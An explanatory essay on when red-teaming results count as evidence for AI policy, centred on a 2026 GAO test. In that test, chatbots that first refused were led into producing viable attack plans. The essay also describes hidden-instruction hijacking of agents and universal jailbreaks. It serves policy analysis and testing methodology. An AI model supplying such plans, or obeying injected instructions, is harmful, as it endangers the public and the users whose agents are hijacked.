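# When adversarial testing results count as evidence for AI policymaking

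## What is adversarial testing of AI, and how do its results reach policymakers?

Adversarial testing of AI, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system do what its developer says it should not do. A tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, reveal private data or produce abusive text. An input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak. Developers began running these tests to find faults they could fix, but legislators and regulators now read the results too and have to judge what the results prove.

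AI red teaming takes its name and much of its method from cybersecurity. In October 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, explained that a cybersecurity red team imitates an adversary's attack on an organisation. It added that red teaming of generative AI is closer to penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In cybersecurity, the tester and the host organisation agree in advance on goals, the kind of attacker to consider, rules of engagement and reporting. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds less commitment to such agreements in AI red teaming, where critics complain of unclear disclosure procedures.

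In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that defined adversarial testing, or red teaming, as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. The order told developers of high-risk models to disclose their test results. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, welcomed it but warned that loosely defined tests could become a rubber stamp for industry. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators have nevertheless begun to treat safety evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how testers have also moved from qualitative findings about what can go wrong to numbers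 that rank one system against another.

### How a test runs

Testers begin by choosing a behaviour to elicit. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) advise in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* starting from a hypothesis about what the risk is, who poses it and who would suffer. This choice limits what a test can find. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that a discriminatory system can appear fair if nobody asks the team to look for discrimination.

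The wording of the task also affects test results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single risk area with a list of subcategories, and engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacking program and its method the same and varying only the instructions. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and those that explicitly defined the harm with lower ones. Because the attackers were AI agents, the study doesn't establish how large the effect would be for human testers.

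Testers next need access to the model. Ahmad and colleagues compare four stages: a model before any safeguards, a model with some of them, a model with nearly all of them, and the product that customers use. Testing an early model lets the developer see risks before adding protections, but the model does not behave like the finished product. Testing the product itself avoids this problem, but by then the public already has it. The news site CyberScoop reported that, for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models without guardrails and prototypes of its safeguards. Testers don't need the developer to give them access when the weights, the numbers that make up a model, are free to download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, ran a Chinese model on its own servers for its *Assessment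 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and cautioned that tests through the developer's online service might give different results.

Testers then make their attempts, using inputs that people write by hand, that programs generate in bulk, or that people write and programs expand into a larger set. Testers count results in trials. A trial can be one response, one prompt or one whole campaign. A campaign is a series of linked attempts by one tester, who adapts each attempt to the previous answers, and it has one overall outcome. If a tester succeeds only with the 200th and final message of a campaign, that is one success in one trial if the campaign is the trial, or one in 200 if each prompt is.

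A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether an output counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues represent the judge as a function that takes the prompt and the response and returns 1 or 0. They stress that it only approximates the standard testers care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a policy. Simple judges look for particular words. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. A compliant answer may also be of little use to an attacker. When CAISI scored GLM-5.2's answers for relevant detail as well as compliance, it found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail.

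The last step is reporting the results. OpenAI asks its external testers to record each prompt and output, the category of harm, and a risk level with their reasons for it. It discloses some of this in the system cards that accompany its models. Reporting varies elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues found that some teams released full prompts, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some publications mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

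### Who does the testing

Developers run their own testing teams and bring in outside subject experts, academic groups and specialist firms. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, shows that professionals use the term "red teaming" loosely. Staff at contracting firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager likened it to content moderation done in advance.

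Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic were already volunteering unreleased models to CAISI when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the programme in May 2026, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests*. Security companies test other firms' products. Cisco researchers got chatbots to give information about biological weapons with success rates of up to 88%, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Campaign groups and journalists usually test through the same public interface as any customer. Most of these testers have a stake in the outcome. Developers want to release their models, for example, and security companies sell protection.

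### The five forms of a result

The simplest result is a single example of a failure. While testing GPT-4o's speech functions, OpenAI's red teamers found cases where the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. One such recording shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

A count also reports the total number of attempts. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software, and the model refused none of them.

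An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge accepts as achieved, under a stated counting rule (for instance, whether one success in ten tries is enough). The trade publication GovConExec reported that, in an earlier CAISI evaluation, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts, compared with 8% for American models. People generalise more readily from percentages than from counts. Chouldechova and colleagues show the danger with an invented case in which one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. Those rates describe only the attacks that someone ran, so calling the first method superior is an inference about attacks that nobody has run yet.

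A clean result is a test in which the testers observe no failure. CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an agent with email, calendars and documents, and tried to hijack it by diverting it to an attacker's task. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then had a program search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones. The clean result on public attacks therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would resist new ones.

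Finally, testers can report how much time or effort they needed to succeed. The UK institute twice looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse in the first test and more than 7 hours in the second. The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models were broken for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks. Because the UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, effort now distinguishes systems better than success alone. But effort measures the strength of a system's safeguards, not how dangerous the system is. The institute cautions that a system's compliance does not show whether the information it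 gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Three jobs in policy

A result can put a problem on the agenda, justify a rule, or show compliance with one.

Legislators usually set an agenda through hearings. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, would hold an early hearing on AI risks after a covert GAO test of four chatbots. An existence proof can be enough to set an agenda, since the only question is whether the problem deserves attention.

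A rule needs more evidence, because it covers systems and situations that no one has tested. The stakes in legislation have risen quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to stop unsafe releases. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before release.

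Test results also reach agencies while they draft rules, through comments from companies and citizens. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines what kinds of evidence commenters cite and how they are connected to it. One concern is information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. A developer that cites its own red-team results in a comment is supplying evidence for a decision in which it has a stake.

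Governments can also use these results to decide which AI systems to buy. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published the DeepSeek evaluation with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that it "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although the tests covered only one company's models. Similarly, the UK government presented the longer jailbreak times as a sign of "huge strides" in safeguards, but the institute's own account is more mixed, with some recent systems still open to basic attacks.

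To show compliance, the developer usually presents the test results. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats adversarial testing as central to the technical file that companies prepare under the EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. It recommends that firms keep records of their red-team plans, runs and repairs, because without repeatable tests they would struggle to withstand an audit by a national authority. Regulators could also use those records against the firm in enforcement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

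A law that mentions red teaming may require very little. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses a five-step scale to grade how national policies treat red teaming, from no mention to comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. A policy that encourages red teaming without defining it reaches the second step.

### When a result is evidence

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable. Kaur sets the hypothesis that a system poses elevated risk against the hypothesis that its risk is acceptable, which gives:

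likelihood ratio = probability of the result if risk is elevated ÷ probability of the result if risk is acceptable

A ratio above 1 favours elevated risk, a ratio below 1 favours acceptable risk, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. Kaur's example of a ratio of 1 is an attack procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against both safe and unsafe models. Despite the high success rate, testers cannot use the outcome to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

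The same arithmetic applies to a judge's verdict. *Agentic Security* estimates that a simple word-matching judge flags about 90% of genuine successes and about 30% of harmless responses, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The probability that a flagged response is a genuine success also depends on the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs per trial in a defined population of uses or attacks. If the base rate is one in ten, then of 1,000 attacks, 100 succeed and the judge flags 90 of them, while 900 fail and the judge flags 270. Of the 360 flags, 90 are correct, so a flag is weak evidence that raises the probability of a genuine success from 10% to 25%.

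Chance also affects any rate measured over a limited number of trials. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. If 5 of 50 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 10% and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. If 50 of 500 succeed, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 8% to 13%. Some reports give standard errors instead, as CAISI does for its hijacking rates. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the observed rate.

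The UK institute also gives an interval for uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other means available. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies above it, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

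A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in scoring. With the word-matching judge, the measured success rate would be 36% when the true rate is 10%. More trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate, to about 35% to 37% after 10,000 attacks.

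## What did the US watchdog's 2026 test of four chatbots show?

In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary customers and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks in the United States. All four chatbots refused at first but later helped. The full account is in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 61-page report dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

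GAO normally reviews how government bodies work, not private products. Kevin Walsh, who directs its IT and cybersecurity audits, explained the exception in a video interview that the agency released with the report, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercially available AI to worsen national security risks and cause economic harm. One confirmed case is enough to show how something could happen, and GAO's test was suited to finding one.

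### How GAO set up the test

After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then used usage statistics to identify the four most popular platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, tested each platform once, and reported the results with the platforms labeled A to D.

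GAO set out to examine only these four chatbots, so they are not a sample of a larger group. It did sample conversations, making one extended attempt on each platform. Random assignment kept the investigators from matching a platform to the scenario they expected it to fail. But no platform faced both scenarios, so the results don't show how Platform A would have handled the grid scenario or Platform C the bomb scenario.

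*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by a business founder who writes about chatbot failures, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and undercover identities that suggested limited knowledge of AI. They started on free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adapting each new prompt to earlier answers.

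Each test was therefore a single campaign whose result depended on the change of approach. If GAO had stopped after the prewritten prompts, it would have reported a clean result for all four products. CAISI found a similar gap between ready-made and tailored attacks on GLM-5.2.

GAO also set a stopping rule, as Brinsa reports. A test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The time limit meant that a test could end without a success. If testers can carry on indefinitely, they may continue until something works, and a success is then weaker evidence about the product. Because the investigators stopped at the first success, they didn't learn whether the same platform would have produced such information again the next day or for another tester.

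### What the investigators obtained

Every platform produced the information in less than 12 hours, under half the time allowed. GAO cautioned that the time could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience.

GAO's results table has seven rows of questions about each platform, such as whether it suggested a location and whether GAO could verify that the information was sufficient to carry out an attack. The answers were almost the same for all four platforms. The main exception was timing, which three platforms suggested and one did not.

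The table also shows that every platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got past these measures each time with techniques that GAO calls common but did not publish.

One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, according to Brinsa. By then the investigators had what they wanted. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. Such late enforcement might still help against someone planning a real attack, who would need time to prepare, but GAO measured what a user could extract, not whether a company would identify the user in time to stop them.

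### How GAO checked the answers

A chatbot can produce a confident-sounding plan that would never work, so GAO needed experts to assess the plans. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department and a director at an association of electric companies. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an impact.

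The investigators also visited suggested locations, found suggested materials on sale and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build a device or attack anything. Brinsa adds that GAO acknowledged it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

According to Brinsa, GAO defined "viable" narrowly. Information was viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, even if the attack could still fail for outside reasons such as the weather or police action. The answers also contained mistakes. Mascaro reported that the investigators noted roads in the wrong place in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. A plotter could discover these errors the same way GAO did, so they don't invalidate the finding. They do show that GAO was judging the information as a whole when it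 called it "viable".

This check was much more demanding than using a program to look for forbidden words, or even having a person mark whether the chatbot complied, so the four successes are hard to dismiss as harmless text. But it doesn't show that a novice could carry out the plan, because professionals assessed the answers.

### What GAO withheld, and the limits of the test

GAO withheld the prompts, the detailed instructions the chatbots gave, and which chatbot produced which result. Walsh said GAO withheld the prompts and instructions for safety reasons. Doing so protects the public but prevents outsiders from repeating the test or checking how the investigators interpreted a particular answer. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

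According to the web page that introduces GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, and the danger was how quickly the platforms combined it into viable plans, "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The 12 hours come from the test, but the weeks or months appear to be an estimate, because GAO's outline of its method mentions no comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI. Without such a group, the test cannot measure uplift.

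GAO tested each platform only once. It also described its sample as not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of how 11 outlets covered the report. Strictly, only a result can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one like it. In practice, the description here means that four campaigns are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

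### How the companies replied

GAO interviewed officials from the four companies and printed their letters in the report. Each company said its products had improved since the test. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it "continues to work diligently" on the safety of each new release.

The claim of improvement does not change the finding about the spring versions, but it does bear on the versions people were using in November. In response, Walsh told reporters that the companies had assured GAO this was an area of ongoing research, but that GAO still concluded the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. That conclusion also goes beyond the test, because GAO had no results for the November versions. The companies' assurances, meanwhile, gave the public no way to confirm the improvements. Repeating the four campaigns on the newer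 products would test both claims directly.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, went further in its objections. It conceded that a persistent tester can extract harmful answers from a chatbot and wrote that it took the finding seriously, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also said it expects attackers to beat any one safeguard and therefore relies on several layers of them. On that view, one harmful answer shows that some layers failed, but GAO's test was not designed to show whether another layer would have stopped the person.

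Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, FedScoop reports. The test's design gives good reason to reject any ranking. A difference between two platforms' results could come from the product, the scenario, the investigators' improvisation or chance, and GAO can't separate these causes with only one test per platform. GAO did not rank the companies and removed their names from the results, but it presented the four platforms side by side in one table, which makes it tempting to compare them.

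OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. Walsh described a similar exchange with a company that FedScoop does not name. That company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and reported that a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Both accounts may concern ChatGPT, since the totals are close. The three thirds add up to all the responses, so any failures would have to be small enough to disappear in rounding, as three in 325 would be.

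Walsh said of the company's breakdown, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" The investigators still got the information they wanted, so Walsh thought the safeguards had not worked.

OpenAI treated each response as a trial and judged it against its own policy, which gave a failure rate under 1%. GAO treated the whole campaign as one trial and judged it by whether the user ended up with viable information, so its one trial on ChatGPT was a failure. The two findings are compatible, because three bad answers may be enough to make a conversation harmful even when nearly all the others are acceptable. GAO's unit is better for the question Hassan asked, because a plotter needs only one successful campaign and loses little from hundreds of refusals. OpenAI's count is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how often a safeguard makes the wrong decision.

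### The reception in Congress

Hassan presented the report on a call with reporters the day it was released and told them, "We need to act now." She promised an early hearing, which is also meant to cover ways to improve safety, but it can't be held until the new Congress takes over in January 2027. The Associated Press brought the story to a wide audience, and CBS News also ran its report as *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

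Republicans had shown interest in the subject before the report came out. In November 2025 the House passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger on terrorism risks from generative AI. In March 2026 Pfluger, who chairs a House subcommittee, asked GAO for a separate review (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*, 2026).

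Pfluger wanted to know how AI has changed what violent extremists can do and how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. MeriTalk's *Rep Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* reports that GAO accepted the request but was waiting for staff to finish other work before it began. Such a review could provide evidence about real extremists, which the covert test lacks because investigators played the part.

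### What people said and what GAO tested

GAO described the finding in three ways, each stronger than the last. The report's summary says the chatbots "produced feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". Its title says GAO used them to "Create Viable Attack Plans". The agency's web page says its prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". The test best supports the summary's wording, because GAO carried out no attack and could not verify every step.

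News outlets also differed over whether to say the safeguards had "failed". The written report describes how the safeguards responded and investigators then got around them, while Walsh said publicly that they failed in "our single test of each of these companies", as The Stochastic Parrot found. Both descriptions fit the events, but a reader who sees only "failed" could conclude that the safeguards never responded.

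The table below sets other statements about the report beside what GAO did.

| Statement | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| Walsh: the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them" | Supported for the spring versions. One success on each platform is enough to show that control was incomplete. |
| Walsh: working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology" | Too strong. Each platform misjudged one persistent user, but each also refused some of that user's requests. |
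| GAO: "we could have caused grave harm" by carrying out the plans | Supported as a possibility. It depends on expert judgement and partial checks. |
| GAO: misuse is "a growing risk to national and economic security" | The test cannot show growth, because GAO ran it in one period only. |
| Hassan: a terrorist can "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack | Partly supported. Two of the four tests concerned mass casualties. GAO's investigators set the time, and other users might need more or less. |
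| Hassan: the threat "is no longer theoretical" | The test shows that chatbots could help. Evidence of actual misuse comes from elsewhere, such as the shootings in Florida and Canada that, authorities say, gunmen planned with AI. |
| Hassan: without action by Congress, an AI-planned attack is a matter of "when — not if" | A forecast. GAO did not measure how many people attempt this or how far a law would deter them. |
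| CBS News, in its headline: the platforms planned an attack "when asked to" | Misleading. All four refused at first, and the prewritten prompts failed on every platform. |
| ABC News, in its opening sentence: the leading platforms created plans for homemade bombs | True of two platforms. GAO tested the other two on the electrical grid. |

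## What does one successful attack say about how often attacks succeed?

One successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives very little information about how often it happens. Suppose a developer states that no user can get its chatbot to help build a bomb. The statement covers every possible conversation, so one confirmed counterexample refutes it, no matter how many refusals come before or after. A success has zero probability if the true success rate is zero and some positive probability at any other rate, so the likelihood ratio against the developer's claim is infinite.

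This logic requires the success to be genuine. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 300 answers from a perfectly safe system is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A long search with a slightly unreliable judge will therefore usually seem to show that a safe system fails. Someone has to check the particular answer used as proof, as GAO did with the help of outside experts.

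A genuine success doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A system that fails on half of all attempts and one that fails once in a million can produce the same transcript of a successful attack. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how many attempts the tester made.

### Stopping at the first success

Many testers stop as soon as something works. Suppose a tester's first success comes on the 300th try, and the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened on the others. The obvious estimate of the success rate is 1 in 300, or 0.33%. The 95% confidence interval around it comes from asking which rates would make this outcome surprising:

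- At a very low rate, a success as early as the 300th try would be surprising. The lower limit is the rate at which it would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives about 0.008%.
- At a high rate, 299 failures in a row would be surprising. Solving (1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 1.2%.

The upper limit is almost 150 times the lower one. The interval stays wide in relative terms no matter which attempt succeeds first, because it is based on only one success.

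| First success on try | Simple estimate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 34% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.008% to 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.0008% to 0.12% |

The simple estimate also tends to be too high. If many testers attacked a system where each try had a 0.1% chance of success, and each stopped at the first success and reported one divided by the number of tries, their estimates would average about 0.7%. The few who succeeded within ten tries would report rates of 10% or more and pull the average up.

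Stopping early is much less of a problem if the tester publishes the number of tries. Suppose attacks succeed either 1% or 0.1% of the time. A first success on the 10th try is about nine times as probable at the higher rate. A first success on the 300th try is about two thirds as probable at the higher rate, so it slightly favours the lower one. But if the tester would have kept going until an attack worked, and reports only that one did, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, because success was certain at either rate. GAO avoided this problem by setting a time limit in advance.

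A tester who wants to know how often attacks succeed should keep going after the first success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop that does this for language model tests. It continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This requires more testing than stopping at the first success, and is unnecessary for a tester who only needs to show that an attack can succeed.

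### What counts as one trial

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as a trial. For GAO's test, OpenAI counted 3 bad responses out of 325, according to Brinsa. That is a rate of 0.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.7% if the responses were independent. GAO counted campaigns instead, and 4 out of 4 succeeded, a rate of 100%.

Four successes in four trials support a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 47% on the success rate, but they do not prove a rate of 100%. If each campaign succeeds with probability p, all four succeed with probability p⁴, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.47. At any lower rate, four straight successes would have less than a 5% chance. The bound is one-sided because the data give no reason to rule out any high rate, including 100%.

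If each response had an independent 0.9% chance of being bad, a conversation of 325 responses would contain at least one bad response about 95% of the time. A product can therefore have a low failure rate per response and still fail in nearly every long campaign.

The trials in both counts were probably not independent. The investigators who collected the 325 responses adapted each prompt to the previous answers, so the chance of a bad response probably changed during testing. They also stopped once they had what they wanted. A different tester might have needed 50 responses or 1,000, which would have given a different rate per response for the same product.

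The four campaigns were separate, but the same agency ran them and may have carried lessons from one to the next. In the extreme case, where one success guaranteed the other three, the four results would count as only one, and the lower bound would fall from 47% to 5%. The platforms probably differ too. The 47% bound can still hold for their average, but for any single platform GAO has one success in one trial, so the bound is again 5%, which is weak support for a statement such as "this product fails about half the time".

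This uncertainty affects estimates of how often further attempts would work, but not the narrower finding that all four chatbots had the weakness in spring 2026.

Developers and critics can also shift the success rate in their favor by choosing what counts as a trial. If GAO's investigators had sent ChatGPT ten times as many messages and the extra ones had all been harmless, OpenAI's figure would have dropped from 0.9% to about 0.09%, even though the user would have obtained the same information. A critic can raise the rate by counting a whole campaign with no time limit as one trial, since such a campaign eventually succeeds against almost anything. A rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states what one trial was, how long it could last and what counted as success.

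### The attacker who needs only one success

Security specialists often reply that a low success rate is no comfort, because a determined attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that one try fails is (1 − p), and the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With p = 0.001, this is 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone who can automate the attempts and run them overnight.

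CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of repeated attacks on an AI agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The testers hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. They used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25 attempts per attack.

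That is a large rise, but the formula predicts a larger one. At a fixed 57% per try, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries is over 99.99%. The actual rise was probably smaller because 57% is an average over attacks with very different chances of success. Suppose that a fifth of the attacks could never work and the rest worked 71% of the time. The average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and would level off at 80% by 25 attempts, because a fifth of the attacks would still fail. CAISI's results may not follow this pattern exactly, but it did find that attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others.

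Calculating the success rate of repeated attempts from a report's average rate for one attempt gives too high a figure whenever the chance of success varies from case to case, even if the attempts are independent. A policymaker who wants to know what a persistent attacker could do should ask for results after many attempts rather than extrapolate from one.

Attackers can also learn, in which case the formula underestimates their success. For the same model, CAISI and British red teamers developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. An attacker who kept repeating an 11% attack, with the same chance each time, would need about 15 tries to match one try with the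 best new attack.

Larger budgets also raise success rates when the AI system is the attacker. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that AI models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text. A success rate measured under a tight budget can therefore understate how often a better-funded attacker would succeed.

An attacker needs only one success, but each failed try risks losing the account. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.1%, and after each failure there is a 1% chance that the company notices and closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%, compared with 63% for 1,000 tries with no risk of a ban. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%. Account bans therefore make an attack take more effort without making it impossible, and how much protection they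 give depends on how hard it is to open another account.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. Repetition helps most where the computer confirms success immediately, as it does when a thief guesses a password or a hijacked agent sends the money or runs the program. But a novice who collects 1,000 answers about explosives may be unable to tell the one accurate answer from several that look just as good, and testing them is dangerous.

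### Expert effort as a measure

If persistence can defeat most safeguards, it is more useful to ask how much persistence is needed. The newest such figures from the UK's AISI are still those from December 2025, which show the time needed rising from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, an increase AISI puts at about 40 times.

The two tests differed in method as well as time. In the quicker test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. In the slower one, the expert had to develop a new attack, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer. Both attacks got similar results once they worked, so the later system's safeguards had made it harder to attack without reducing what a successful attacker could get from it.

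The figure of 40 is uncertain because AISI gives only one time for each system, and the time to a first success, like the number of tries, depends partly on luck. If experts find jailbreaks at a steady average rate per hour, these two times are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. Experts work more methodically than this assumes, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The later system also required a new attack, which supports the conclusion that it was harder to break, but the evidence for how much harder is much weaker.

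The 7 hours also come from one of the best-defended areas, biological misuse. AISI found that the same model could take much less time to break when the request concerned something else. Even for the same kind of biological request, experts needed very different amounts of time to break two recent models from different companies. Open-weight models took very little time to break, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The 7-hour figure is therefore close to the best case, and a minister who cites it for AI systems in general would overstate how hard most are to break.

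More capable models are not automatically harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work companies put into them. This is useful to regulators because it suggests that weak safeguards often result from companies' choices, which a rule could change.

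The effort needed to find an attack is an imperfect measure of public risk because only the first attacker has to make it. One universal jailbreak yields many answers, and once someone publishes the method, everyone else can use it in minutes. The developer of a closed system can then fix the weakness, which makes attacks harder again, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies it no longer controls. Automation can also reduce the effort. In February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and hours of expert labour are a less useful measure of risk when a program can do part of the work.

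### Which policy questions need a base rate

When harm comes from accidents in ordinary use, policymakers need to know the base rate of failure. Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to answer questions from the public. Nobody is trying to make it fail, so the number of people it misleads is roughly the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate per conversation. With ten million conversations a year, it would mislead about ten people if it failed once in a million conversations, and about 10,000 if it failed once in a thousand. A single successful attack is consistent with both rates. A red team's success rate can't be used to choose between them either, because red teams, unlike ordinary users, choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

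Rates this low are hard to measure with small tests. If one conversation in a million fails, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get more from such a test. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad output, even when the probability is tiny, rather than waiting for the model to produce one. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extend the trend to much larger numbers of queries.

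The researchers concentrate on the highest probabilities because a few unusual queries can account for most of the risk. Ten million queries that each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad output together produce 0.01 expected failures, while a single query with a 10% chance produces 0.1. The researchers' forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to about a thousand times the number of queries tested. The forecasts depend on real users sending the same mix of queries as the test. An attacker deliberately looks for the unusual queries that are likely to produce bad outputs, so a forecast for ordinary use would underestimate how often attacks succeed.

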